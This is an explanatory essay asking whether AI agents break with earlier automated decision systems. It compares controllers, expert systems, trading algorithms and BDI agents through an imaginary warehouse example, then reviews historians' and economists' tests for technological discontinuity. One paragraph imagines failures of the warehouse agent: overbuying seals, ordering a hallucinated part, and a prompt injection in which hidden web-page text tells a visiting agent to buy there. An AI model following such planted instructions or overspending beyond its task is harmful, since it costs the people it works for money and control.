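# Are AI agents a break with earlier automated decision systems?

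## Earlier automated decision systems and today's AI agents

An automated decision system is any machine or program that turns inputs into a decision or an action without a person deciding each case. Thermostats are an example, as are programs that approve loans or trade shares. The newest such systems are AI agents, in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and continues until it reaches a goal or stops. People who build and study agents disagree about whether they are a new kind of machine or a newer version of an old one. Three older designs are natural comparisons: the controller, the expert system and the trading algorithm. For each, it helps to know its inputs, what makes the decision, its outputs, and who wrote the procedure for deciding.

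A small job makes the differences easier to see. Picture a warehouse that stocks a rubber seal for pumps. It uses 40 seals a week, a delivery takes two weeks, and the seals come from Supplier A. Somebody or something has to reorder them before they run out. Then Supplier A goes bankrupt. (The warehouse and all its figures are imaginary.)

### Controllers

A controller compares a measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The classic example is the centrifugal governor on a steam engine. Two weighted balls hang on arms from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and pull a linkage that partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. The weight of the balls and the length of the arms determine the valve position for each shaft speed, so the engineer who chose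 them settled in advance how the governor would respond to any speed.

In the warehouse, the measurement is a stock count. A buyer set the target at 300 seals and the reorder point at 120, which is enough for the two-week delivery plus an extra week. When the count falls to 120, the program orders the missing 180 from Supplier A.

Supplier A's bankruptcy doesn't change the count, so the controller sends the order as usual. If it counts only the seals on the shelf, it finds too few at every daily check and sends another order to a firm that has stopped trading. Many stock systems avoid such double ordering by also counting seals on order, but then the 180 undelivered seals stay in the total. After three weeks the shelf is empty, but the total is still 180, which is above the threshold of 120. The controller therefore sends no order, and the warehouse doesn't learn of the problem until somebody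 notices the empty shelf.

### Expert systems

An expert system reasons with if-then rules that its builders collected from human specialists. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of older and newer agent software, describes its two parts as a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts to answer a question. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections. It applied rules from physicians to a patient's details and laboratory results, then produced a diagnosis and a suggested treatment. A doctor could ignore the suggestion, so MYCIN is a borderline case of an automated decision system, whereas a rule-based system that sends its own purchase orders clearly is one.

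For the warehouse, the builders interview a senior buyer and write down three rules:

- IF stock is at or below 120, THEN order 180 seals from the first supplier on the list.
- IF an order is ten days late, THEN place the same order with the next supplier.
- IF a supplier is insolvent, THEN remove it from the list.

If someone enters the fact that Supplier A is insolvent, the program switches to Supplier B and can print the chain of rules that led there. If nobody enters it, the program switches only when the lateness rule fires on day 24. By then the warehouse has been out of seals for three days, and it waits another two weeks for new ones. The lateness rule helps here only by luck, since the buyer who supplied it was probably thinking of snow and strikes. If Supplier B has closed too and the list has no third name, the program can't suggest another supplier. Engineers use the term brittleness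 for this kind of sudden failure on cases just outside those the builders had in mind. Bădică and colleagues regard it as the main weakness of such systems, which could match or beat human experts in their narrow fields.

### Trading algorithms

A trading algorithm decides when to send orders to a market, at what price and in what size. It applies a formula or a statistical model to prices, quotes and trading volumes, often along with a trader's instruction, such as a quantity of shares to buy by the end of the day. An exchange can match the resulting orders with no further human action. Programmers and analysts write the strategy, but they commonly let a computer fit its parameters to past prices. Part of the procedure therefore comes from data rather than a specialist's knowledge, and decision systems had such learned components before language models existed.

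Suppose the seal-makers now post their quotes on an electronic marketplace. The warehouse's algorithm keeps a 30-day average of the lowest quote and buys whenever a new quote is at least 5 per cent below that average. It buys more when the discount is deeper, up to a spending cap. An analyst chose the 5 per cent threshold by testing different values on last year's quotes.

This algorithm can detect the bankruptcy only through a change in price. If Supplier A's quotes disappear and the remaining firms raise theirs, no quote meets the threshold, and the algorithm buys nothing even as stock runs out, because the stock count is not one of its inputs. If a liquidator instead sells off Supplier A's last seals at half price, the algorithm spends up to its cap within a second, before anyone can check whether the seals are a bargain or will never arrive. The lack of time for human review has also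 been a problem, on a far larger scale, in some market crashes.

### AI agents

In the last design, the part that decides is a large language model. This is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Further training, partly on human judgements of its answers, turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

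A language model contains no list of rules that an engineer can read. Bădică and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to update. Someone who maintains a rule base can add a new fact, and the program will use it from then on. With a language model, a user can put the fact in the prompt, where it works only for that session, or a developer can retrain the model on it, which is slow and expensive. The model's output is a plausible continuation of the text, but it is sometimes false, which people in the field call hallucination.

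On its own a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the scaffold, connects it to tools and runs it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, is deflating about how little this takes: agents are typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop goes like this:

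1. A person states a goal in words. The scaffold puts it into the model's input, together with a description of each tool.
2. The model produces some reasoning or a plan, and then chooses an action.
3. It expresses the action as a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary code in the scaffold reads the call and executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input. This may be a stock figure, a web page or an error message.
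5. The model, with this longer input, chooses the next action.
6. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer in place of a tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit such as a maximum number of rounds. Along the way the agent may pause and ask a person for information or approval.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, write the cycle as mathematics. At step t the world is in a state Sₜ, and the agent receives only a partial observation of it, Oₜ. The agent's memory is then

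Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁),

where μ is the rule for updating memory. It combines the previous memory, the new observation, the previous round's reasoning Zₜ₋₁ and the feedback Eₜ₋₁ from the last action. The model draws new reasoning Zₜ from a probability distribution that depends on Mₜ and Oₜ, and then an action Aₜ from one that depends on Zₜ and Mₜ. The world moves to Sₜ₊₁, feedback Eₜ comes back, and the cycle starts again.

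The survey calls this a control system, and like the governor, it measures, acts and measures again. But the governor has nothing that corresponds to Z. The word "draws" means that two runs of an agent from the same starting point can differ, whereas the three-rule program above would always give the same answer.

In the warehouse example, the manager types "keep us supplied cheaply" and gives the agent access to the stock database, email, web search and a purchase form with a spending limit. The agent looks up the stock, finds 120 seals and emails an order to Supplier A. When the email bounces, the agent searches the web for the firm's name, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so, and finds the insolvency notice. It then requests quotes from Suppliers B and C, compares their prices and checks whether they can deliver before the remaining three weeks of stock run out. It either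 places an order with B or first asks the manager whether a new supplier is acceptable.

That run goes well, but it is easy to think of bad ones with the same setup. The agent could buy four years' worth of seals from the liquidator, since the word "cheaply" doesn't rule that out. The model may hallucinate a part number and order the wrong size. Arunkumar and colleagues warn that once a model can act, its hallucinations become concrete failures. A seller's web page may contain hidden text that instructs any visiting agent to buy there, an attack known as prompt injection. If the scaffold stores no memory between runs, next month's run may begin by emailing Supplier A again. An agent without email or web search would get no more news of the bankruptcy than the stock controller did, so the good run depends partly on the tools.

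*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, each a matter of degree. One is underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without its operators or designers specifying how. The others are direct effect on the world, behaviour that looks aimed at a measurable objective, and long-term planning. On this view, running unattended does not by itself make a system an agent. Many factory robots work for long stretches with no operator, but the paper does not call them agents because they act only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

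In practice, the line between agents and earlier systems is not sharp. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which language models and tools follow paths that a programmer has fixed in code. A program that has a model sort suppliers' emails into "confirmed", "delayed" and "other", and then applies fixed reordering rules, is a workflow, though some of Anthropic's customers would call it an agent. Arunkumar and colleagues see developers moving towards systems that combine the two approaches, in which a model makes local decisions within explicit steps and guardrails. A fair amount of what companies sell as agents therefore probably lies between a system of fixed rules and a model that chooses its own steps in a loop.

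### From the steam governor to 2026

- **1788.** James Watt adapts the centrifugal governor to his steam engine. The idea came from milling. As Bissell recounts in a history of automatic control, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton had seen a similar device at work in a London mill, and the two did not try to patent theirs, since Thomas Mead had essentially done so already.
- **1956.** A summer project at Dartmouth College gives artificial intelligence its name.
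- **1969.** Car-makers begin to replace the relay wiring that runs their production lines with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers.
- **1970s.** Stanford researchers build MYCIN. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange starts to route orders to its trading floor electronically.
- **1980s and 1990s.** Expert systems boom in the first decade. In the second, researchers turn to "intelligent agents", programs with explicit goals and plans, and to systems in which several of them interact.
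- **2012.** AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- **2017.** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
- **2020 and 2022.** OpenAI releases GPT-3 and then, in late 2022, ChatGPT.
- **2023.** Chan and colleagues observe that systems able to make long chains of decisions in open-ended settings have not yet reached widespread public use.
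- **2026.** Some large companies, though not yet most, are scaling up their use of agents.

Controllers and AI seem to have separate histories, partly because of how the fields were named. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues were already studying feedback and control under the name cybernetics. According to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy and his co-authors coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal, partly to appeal to their funder and partly to distance themselves from Wiener. Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), a Chinese-language history of AI, argues for continuity within AI on the grounds that AlexNet built on decades of work on network designs and training methods, as well as a large set of labelled images and fast graphics chips. That is true, but having precursors doesn't rule out being new, since even inventions that everybody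 agrees were new had them.

Agents are now capable and common enough for the question to matter in practice. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, and the hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Since May 2026, METR's running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the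 consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue say their organisations are scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

Figures like these show that agents matter, but not that they are new in kind. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration in AI is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle it. The same question arises for the warehouse agent. Someone who looks at its loop will see an improved governor, while someone who looks at the origin of its decision procedure will see that no buyer, physician or analyst ever wrote it down. A third person may care only about whether the seals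 arrive. Whether the agent is a new kind of thing therefore depends on the standard used to judge it.

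## How to tell a gradual advance from a break

Historians, economists and management scholars have proposed several standards for calling a technical change a break, mostly with engines, ships and office machines in mind. One is the size of a jump on a graph. Others concern the effect a machine exploits, the way its parts fit together, the skills it makes useless, or its spread through the economy. A technology can meet one standard and fail another, as the jet engine does.

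### Years ahead of the trend

Suppose the record for a type of machine has risen slowly for decades, and then a new model beats it by a wide margin. One way to measure the jump is to calculate how long the same gain would have taken at the old pace, then subtract the years that actually passed. The result is how many years early the gain arrived. AI Impacts, a research group that studies history for hints about how abruptly AI might advance, describes this method in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

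In symbols, let v₀ be the last record, from year t₀, and v₁ the new one, from year t₁. The recent trend began at a value vₐ in year tₐ. If the trend looks like a straight line, then

jump = (v₁ − v₀) ÷ r − (t₁ − t₀), where r = (v₀ − vₐ) ÷ (t₀ − tₐ).

If it looks exponential, meaning that it grows by a steady percentage, the formula uses logarithms:

jump = ln(v₁ ÷ v₀) ÷ g − (t₁ − t₀), where g = ln(v₀ ÷ vₐ) ÷ (t₀ − tₐ).

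AI Impacts gives an example with a linear trend. Progress had been running at two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The result depends on the shape of the curve. If the trend had started at 400 units, 100 years before the last record, an exponential curve through the same points would make the jump only about 66 years.

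The group counts a jump of at least 10 years as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large. It subtracts the elapsed time, so if a field makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once, that doesn't count as a jump. A researcher also judges by eye whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier data were tidy enough for the new point to be a clear departure from them. The choice between a line and an exponential is also a judgement by eye.

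*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results of applying this test to 37 trends (38 in the project's summary figures). The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, many sent in through Facebook, Quora and a cash bounty, and others found by searching Google for pictures of abrupt-looking graphs. They kept the cases for which they could find usable data. Ten events were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor from 1987.

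AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one jump of this sort in 32 per cent of the trends it examined. That figure is a poor guide to technology in general, because people had proposed these trends on the grounds that they seemed to contain jumps, and AI Impacts offers it only as a loose upper bound. An outside forecaster later tried to correct for this selection by starting from 50 technologies on a general Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Twelve of the 50 seemed to have had a big one. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter checks, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. That third is a rough guess, and the verdicts come from one person reading mostly encyclopedia entries. Still, large, clear jumps seem to happen in a minority of technologies, perhaps a small one.

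A jump on a graph may not be a break. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but this progress couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first plane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have made the trip in 1903. So a series of small improvements produced a huge jump because they all entered the record at once.

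The opposite also happens. AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, partly because the drug before it already worked, although it was terrible to take. The printing press produced no clear jump in the number of books either. The time that book production took to double did drop, from 104 years to 43. A change of pace like that is easy to miss with a test for sudden steps, even if it matters more in the end. (The two often go together: Grace counted a fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.)

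The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, some 400 years ahead of an ordinary trend. But British warships, used as a proxy because data on ships in general were missing, had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. It was also a commercial failure that never filled its cargo holds. Grace suspects that jumps may be more common in features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for all other measures. One possible reason is that when few people are competing to improve a feature, one wealthy enthusiast can improve it a lot.

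### A new working principle

The economist W. Brian Arthur looks at how the machine works rather than at the graph. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) defines a technology as a means to a human purpose. Each technology has a set of components, an architecture that joins them, and a base principle, which is the idea of using some effect to achieve the purpose. For example, radio waves bounce off metal, which is an effect that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Using the echo to find an aircraft is a principle.

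Arthur calls a technology radically novel only if it achieves its purpose through a principle new to that purpose. Purposes, components and even architectures often change without anyone calling the result a new kind of machine, as has happened many times with personal computers. Radar qualifies as radically novel because it detected approaching planes by radio echoes, whereas air defences in the 1930s had listened for their sound. The laser printer also qualifies, because it draws an image with light instead of striking paper with a fixed set of characters, as line printers did. Watt's steam engine only improved on Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but kept the same principle.

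The Watt case shows that the criterion, newness of principle, does not measure importance. Arthur readily admits that an improvement can matter more to the economy than a pure invention.

Whether a principle is "new to that purpose" also depends partly on how the purpose is described. Watt's governor came from milling, so its principle was old if the purpose was to steady a rotating shaft, but new if the purpose was to steady a steam engine. Arthur expects such borderline cases and doesn't offer a rule for settling them.

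In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. Their training in it gives them a sense of which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like. Occasionally, unsolved puzzles pile up and the field moves to a different framework. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied this idea to engineering in 1982. He defined a technological paradigm as a standard way of solving a chosen class of problems with chosen scientific principles and materials, and he called the path of ordinary improvement within it a trajectory. The move from vacuum tubes to semiconductors was a change of paradigm, and the decades of ever smaller components that followed were a trajectory.

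Dosi wanted an alternative to two simpler stories, as STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* explains in its summary of the 1982 paper. In one, demand selects from the technologies already on offer. In the other, science pushes technology forward and economic activity plays no part. Cimoli and Dosi's *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (1995) later used paradigms and trajectories to explain how firms learn. In Dosi's account, a break changes what engineers try next as well as how the current machine works, which is a useful addition to Arthur's test. But a trajectory takes years to become visible, so in the first few years after a change it is hard to tell a new paradigm from an odd product.

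### The argument that all invention is continuous

Some historians would reject the distinction between a gradual advance and a break, because they think every invention grows out of earlier ones. In the 1920s and 1930s, a group of American writers, including Abbott Payson Usher, argued against the idea that inventions come from lone geniuses. Usher described invention in four steps. First, somebody notices an unsatisfied want. Chance or trial and error then brings together everything needed for a solution, and an act of insight follows. Finally, people spend a long time critically revising the idea as they master it and work it into what they already do. In 1988, George Basalla proposed a more Darwinian account, in which new artefacts arise as variations on old ones and the fittest survive.

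There is a good deal of historical evidence for this view. In 1904, three decades before British radar, a German engineer patented a way to use radio waves to prevent collisions at sea. Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 is probably 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in AI Impacts' data, but two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have made far bigger jumps, though the figures for the 1700s are so poor that those jumps may not be real. American cotton production rose as steeply before Whitney's gin as after it.

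Arthur accepts most of this. He writes that inventors always borrow a principle from somewhere, whether other devices, theory or a colleague's passing remark. He also thinks variation and selection fairly describe how existing technologies improve. But he denies that they explain an invention like radar, which "certainly did not emerge from the random variation of 1930s radio circuits". People wanted to detect bombers, searched for an effect that would do it, and then solved one sub-problem after another until they had a working device.

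In his later work, Arthur allows for both descent and novelty. According to the Santa Fe Institute's page on his book *The Nature of Technology*, all technologies descend from earlier ones, and natural phenomena are at the heart of every one. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) adds that most new technologies recombine existing building blocks, but every so often one captures a newly discovered phenomenon.

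An invention can be both a gradual advance and a break, as the atomic bomb was. Its builders separated uranium with pumps, porous barriers and magnets, and when the corrosive gas ate through the seals, they developed a new one out of Teflon. Engineers can trace nearly every part of their plant to earlier technology. But the bomb's energy came from nuclear fission rather than the chemical reactions that powered every earlier explosive, and the effect per kilogram rose from at most about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times.

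The continuity thesis is therefore useful mainly for refuting the argument that something must be a break because nothing like it existed before. If the thesis holds for every invention, it holds for both Watt's condenser and the atomic bomb, so we need another test to tell whether those two differ in kind.

### The parts and the links between them

A company that makes big ceiling fans could be ruined by a rival's small portable fan, even though both fans have a blade, a motor and a control and work in the same way. The portable fan's motor sits in the room, close to a much smaller blade, so the company's engineers need to know how the motor and blade affect each other, which they never had to think about before.

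*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) uses this example to argue that "incremental" and "radical" are too few categories. In its framework, a new product can change the core concepts behind its components, the links between those components, both or neither.

| | Core concepts stay | Core concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay** | Incremental: a better blade for the ceiling fan | Modular: digital dialling replaces analogue dialling in a telephone |
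| **Links change** | Architectural: the portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

Their evidence comes from photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon by shining light through a mask. They collected sales and research costs for every development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic concepts (visible light, a mask, a lens or similar device, and a mechanism to hold everything in place) stayed the same throughout. The links between the components changed four times, and each time a new firm took the lead. Cobilt had the largest share of sales in the first generation, followed by Canon, Perkin-Elmer, GCA and Nikon in the next four.

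Kasper Instruments is an example. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the silicon wafer. Contact damages the mask, so the next generation of aligners held it a tiny distance from the wafer. Kasper was the first to offer such a machine, but its engineers saw it as a modified contact aligner and only slightly altered the mechanism that sets the gap. The precision of that mechanism hardly matters in a contact aligner but is critical in the new design. When customers complained of poor accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, which had usually been the cause with the old machines. When Canon brought out an aligner with a properly redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

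In *Radical Innovation*, a review of research on how established firms cope with such changes, Utterback (1993) summarises the study by saying that no leader in one generation figured prominently in the next. This slightly overstates the result, since by Henderson and Clark's figures Canon had 21 per cent of sales in the generation after the one it led. Henderson and Clark also mention that Kasper had trouble with manufacturing and kept changing its top managers. Their argument still holds, because GCA made the same misreading as Kasper when it dismissed its successor's machine as a copy.

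The table is harder to apply than it looks because people can divide the same system into components differently. A change that leaves the concept of a component unchanged under one division may replace a component under another. Henderson and Clark say that the differences are matters of degree and that they do not want to defend the boundaries between the table's categories.

### Whose skills survive

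Kasper's engineers were good at their jobs, but some of what they knew had become a handicap. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson had made this kind of knowledge their main test in 1986. They first require the new technology to be so much better that no gain in scale, efficiency or design could make the old one competitive. They then classify the change by its effect on existing know-how. By their definitions, quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005), a competence-destroying change requires "new skills, abilities and knowledge" to develop and make the product, while a competence-enhancing change builds on skills that people in the trade already have.

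Tushman and Anderson used data on firms in the airline, cement and minicomputer industries to test whether changes that destroy competence let newcomers in and drive established firms out, while changes that enhance it strengthen the established firms. The basic hypotheses held up, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of the study.

The electronic calculator is a very clear case of a break. Makers of mechanical calculators knew how to build intricate machinery and had sales and repair networks. Electronic calculators required none of this, since they rarely broke and any office-supply shop could sell them. Rothaermel and Hill say the change destroyed everything the older firms were good at.

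The fate of the old firms is usually a less reliable sign. Rothaermel and Hill compare four industries over 26 years and argue that a firm can lose its technical edge and still come out ahead if it owns something specialised that the newcomers need. Biotechnology made much of the older drug companies' research expertise less useful, but the newcomers often needed a partner that could bring a drug to market. Firms can also fail despite having the right skills. Utterback points out that companies under threat often have strong positions in the new technology but keep putting most of their money into the old one. IBM's laboratories were years ahead in RISC, a simpler and faster chip design, but Sun Microsystems brought a RISC workstation to market three years before IBM did. Using this test properly therefore means comparing what people needed to know before and after, not just looking at which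 firms went bankrupt.

### Reach

The remaining standard is the effect on the whole economy. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for one that spreads across many industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent things themselves. Their standard examples are steam power, the electric motor and semiconductors. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Many products, such as the zip fastener, spread almost everywhere without leading to much invention in the industries that use them.

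In 1988, Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez proposed a finer scale with four grades. Incremental innovations are the steady improvements that engineers and workers make to existing products and processes. A radical innovation is one that no amount of such improvement would have produced. Their example is nylon, which nobody could have invented by making better rayon. A new technology system is a cluster of related innovations that affects several branches of the economy, as synthetic materials did. The highest grade is a change of techno-economic paradigm, in which a technology alters costs and working habits nearly everywhere, and firms and governments reorganise around it.

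Watt's steam engine had wide reach without a new working principle. Arthur classes it as only an improvement, yet most people would name it first if asked what launched the age of steam. These views are compatible because Arthur's criterion is about how a device works, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg are interested in what the economy does with it.

A technology's reach shows up late. *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (Bresnahan, 2010), which applies the idea to the computerisation of office work, gives one reason why reach is hard to foresee. Before early products go on sale, knowledge of what is technically possible and knowledge of what buyers would want are scattered among different people. An early product makes some of that knowledge public, and only then can others see how to reuse the invention. Judging a technology's reach in its first years is therefore closer to forecasting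 than to observing. This matters for AI agents, which are only a few years old.

### The jet engine under all five tests

By the 1920s aircraft designers knew that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. But piston engines got too little oxygen there, and propellers had less air to push against. In the 1930s Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each solved this with the turbojet, in which a gas turbine drives a compressor and the exhaust pushes the plane forward.

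Arthur treats the jet engine as a clear example of a break in principle. Whittle considered a series of borrowed ideas, including rockets, a turbine that turned a propeller, and a fan driven by a piston engine, before it occurred to him to replace the piston engine with a turbine. This was a new way of powering an aircraft, even though all of its ingredients had precedents.

The record for airspeed is much less dramatic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and has only one jump worth more than ten years of progress. That jump, worth 19 years, came in 1956 with a British research plane called the Fairey Delta 2. The plane had a jet engine, a Rolls-Royce Avon with an afterburner, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, but jets had been flying since 1939. If the jet engine itself was a break, the jump came 17 years late, and it reflected a powerful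 later jet in an airframe built for supersonic flight. The pace of improvement did change around then, from an average of 16 miles an hour per year to 129.

Henderson and Clark use the jet engine as an example of architectural innovation. The established plane-makers understood that they had to learn about jet engines, but they seem to have expected a modular change, in which one engine replaced another. They didn't see how differently the new engine would interact with the rest of the plane, and this helped Boeing rise to the top of the industry. By Henderson and Clark's own table, though, the jet looks closer to radical innovation, since the concept behind the engine changed along with the links between parts.

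Whether a new technology makes existing skills obsolete depends on which firms one looks at. Tushman and Anderson studied airlines over a period that included the switch to jets and found no competence-destroying change among them. This is plausible, because an airline with jets still needs routes, landing rights, crews and ticket sales, and it can retrain its pilots. But jet engines made much of what piston-engine makers knew useless for fast aircraft.

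The jet engine's reach was moderate. Jets made long-distance travel quick, and related gas turbines later drove ships and generated electricity. But most industries never had to redesign their products or methods around either, as factories did around the electric motor. On Freeman and Perez's scale, the jet engine is a radical innovation and perhaps part of a new technology system, but it falls well short of the top grade.

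None of these verdicts is mistaken. Once jets were in service, they improved gradually. Utterback quotes an estimate that their thrust per unit of weight doubled in two decades. A break in operating principle can begin a long period of gradual progress, and a graph that starts after the break will show only that progress.

### Choosing the level and the measure

Even someone who picks a single test must still make two choices, and either can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence.

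Whether a technology looks like a gradual advance or a break depends partly on the level at which it is described. Arthur points out that the components of a technology are themselves technologies, each with its own purpose and principle, in a hierarchy that may be five or six layers deep. The turbojet is new at the level of the engine. One level up, it is a device that moves a plane by throwing air backwards, which the propeller already did. One level down, its compressor and turbine had both worked in other machines. So someone could use a true description at either the higher or the lower level to argue that the jet was nothing new.

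A warehouse agent can look like an improved governor or like something new, depending on the level of description, and the argument can drag on if each side picks the level that suits it without saying so. The comparison should presumably be made at the level where the older machines differed from one another in the respect that matters. For automated decision systems, that is the part that makes the decision, since every controller, expert system and trading algorithm has inputs, outputs and something in between.

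The other choice is what to measure. By AI Impacts' figures, the transatlantic cable of 1858 put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. When the group measured telecommunications by the amount of information carried times the distance, it found no jump between 1840 and 2015. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive effect per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead of conventional explosives in effect per dollar.

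Even the same measure can give two answers. AI Impacts (2019) found no jump of more than ten years when it drew one straight line through the history of land speed records. When it used several lines instead, two early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead of the trend.

With enough freedom to choose the measure, one can find a jump in anything. AI Impacts gives the made-up example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one street, which shot up when a household there discovered a cheap grocery. The group tried to exclude such measures, and the best protection is probably to choose one that people cared about before the new machine arrived. This is difficult for AI agents because they do many different jobs. For instance, a jump in METR's time horizon on software tasks, or the lack of one, wouldn't necessarily apply to buying rubber seals.

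The most useful test also depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wonders whether the safety rules for trading algorithms will work for agents needs to know about working principles and links, because those determine how a system fails. The skills test is more useful to a warehouse buyer deciding whether to retrain. Neither would learn much from how many years ahead of trend the agent is.

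## The case that AI agents continue earlier automation

Scholars who see AI agents as a continuation of earlier automation point to different kinds of continuity. Some computer scientists note that the concept of an agent is decades old. Other scholars expect society to absorb AI about as slowly as it absorbed electricity. Some Marxist scholars argue that machines, including AI, copy the way employers had already divided up the work. These arguments use different standards for continuity, so one could be right even if another is wrong.

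### The agents of the 1990s

In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an intelligent agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Three decades later, software companies were advertising "agentic" and "multiagentic" AI. Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that these are new labels for the intelligent agents of the 1990s and for multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs cooperate or compete in a shared environment. The field of multi-agent systems gained a standards body in 1996 and has long had its own journals and conferences.

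Researchers in the field usually expect an agent to have four properties. Autonomy means it acts without direct human intervention, and reactivity means it responds in time to changes around it. Proactivity means it takes steps towards a goal instead of only responding, and social ability means it can deal with other agents or people. The warehouse agent has all four. It works through its steps without the manager approving each one, changes course when the email to Supplier A bounces, seeks quotes before the shelf is empty, and writes to suppliers.

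Botti applies the same reasoning to the industry's own examples. IBM illustrates agentic AI with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. A researcher from the older field would consider this an ordinary multi-agent system.

The older field also produced detailed designs. By the late 1980s, researchers knew that programs that planned everything by formal logic were too slow, because the world could change faster than they could replan. Programs that only reacted to each situation were fast but bad at long-term tasks. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design was one way to get some of the speed of reacting and some of the benefits of planning. It comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people reason about what to do.

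A BDI program stores three kinds of data. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are situations it could try to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to. It runs in a loop:

1. The program takes in an observation and revises its beliefs.
2. It uses the beliefs and its current intentions to generate options.
3. It filters the options and commits to some of them.
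4. It acts on its intentions and returns to the first step.

The program keeps an intention until it achieves the goal, the goal turns out to be impossible, or a more important goal replaces it, so it doesn't plan from scratch in every round.

Suppose a BDI program ran the warehouse. It stores the beliefs that there are 120 seals in stock and that Supplier A sells them, and the intention to buy 180 from A. When the email bounces, it revises the belief about A and drops the intention as impossible. It then searches its library of plans, which a programmer wrote in advance, for another way to get seals. If the library includes a plan for ordering from Supplier B, the program uses it. If no plan is suitable, it can only stop and report the problem.

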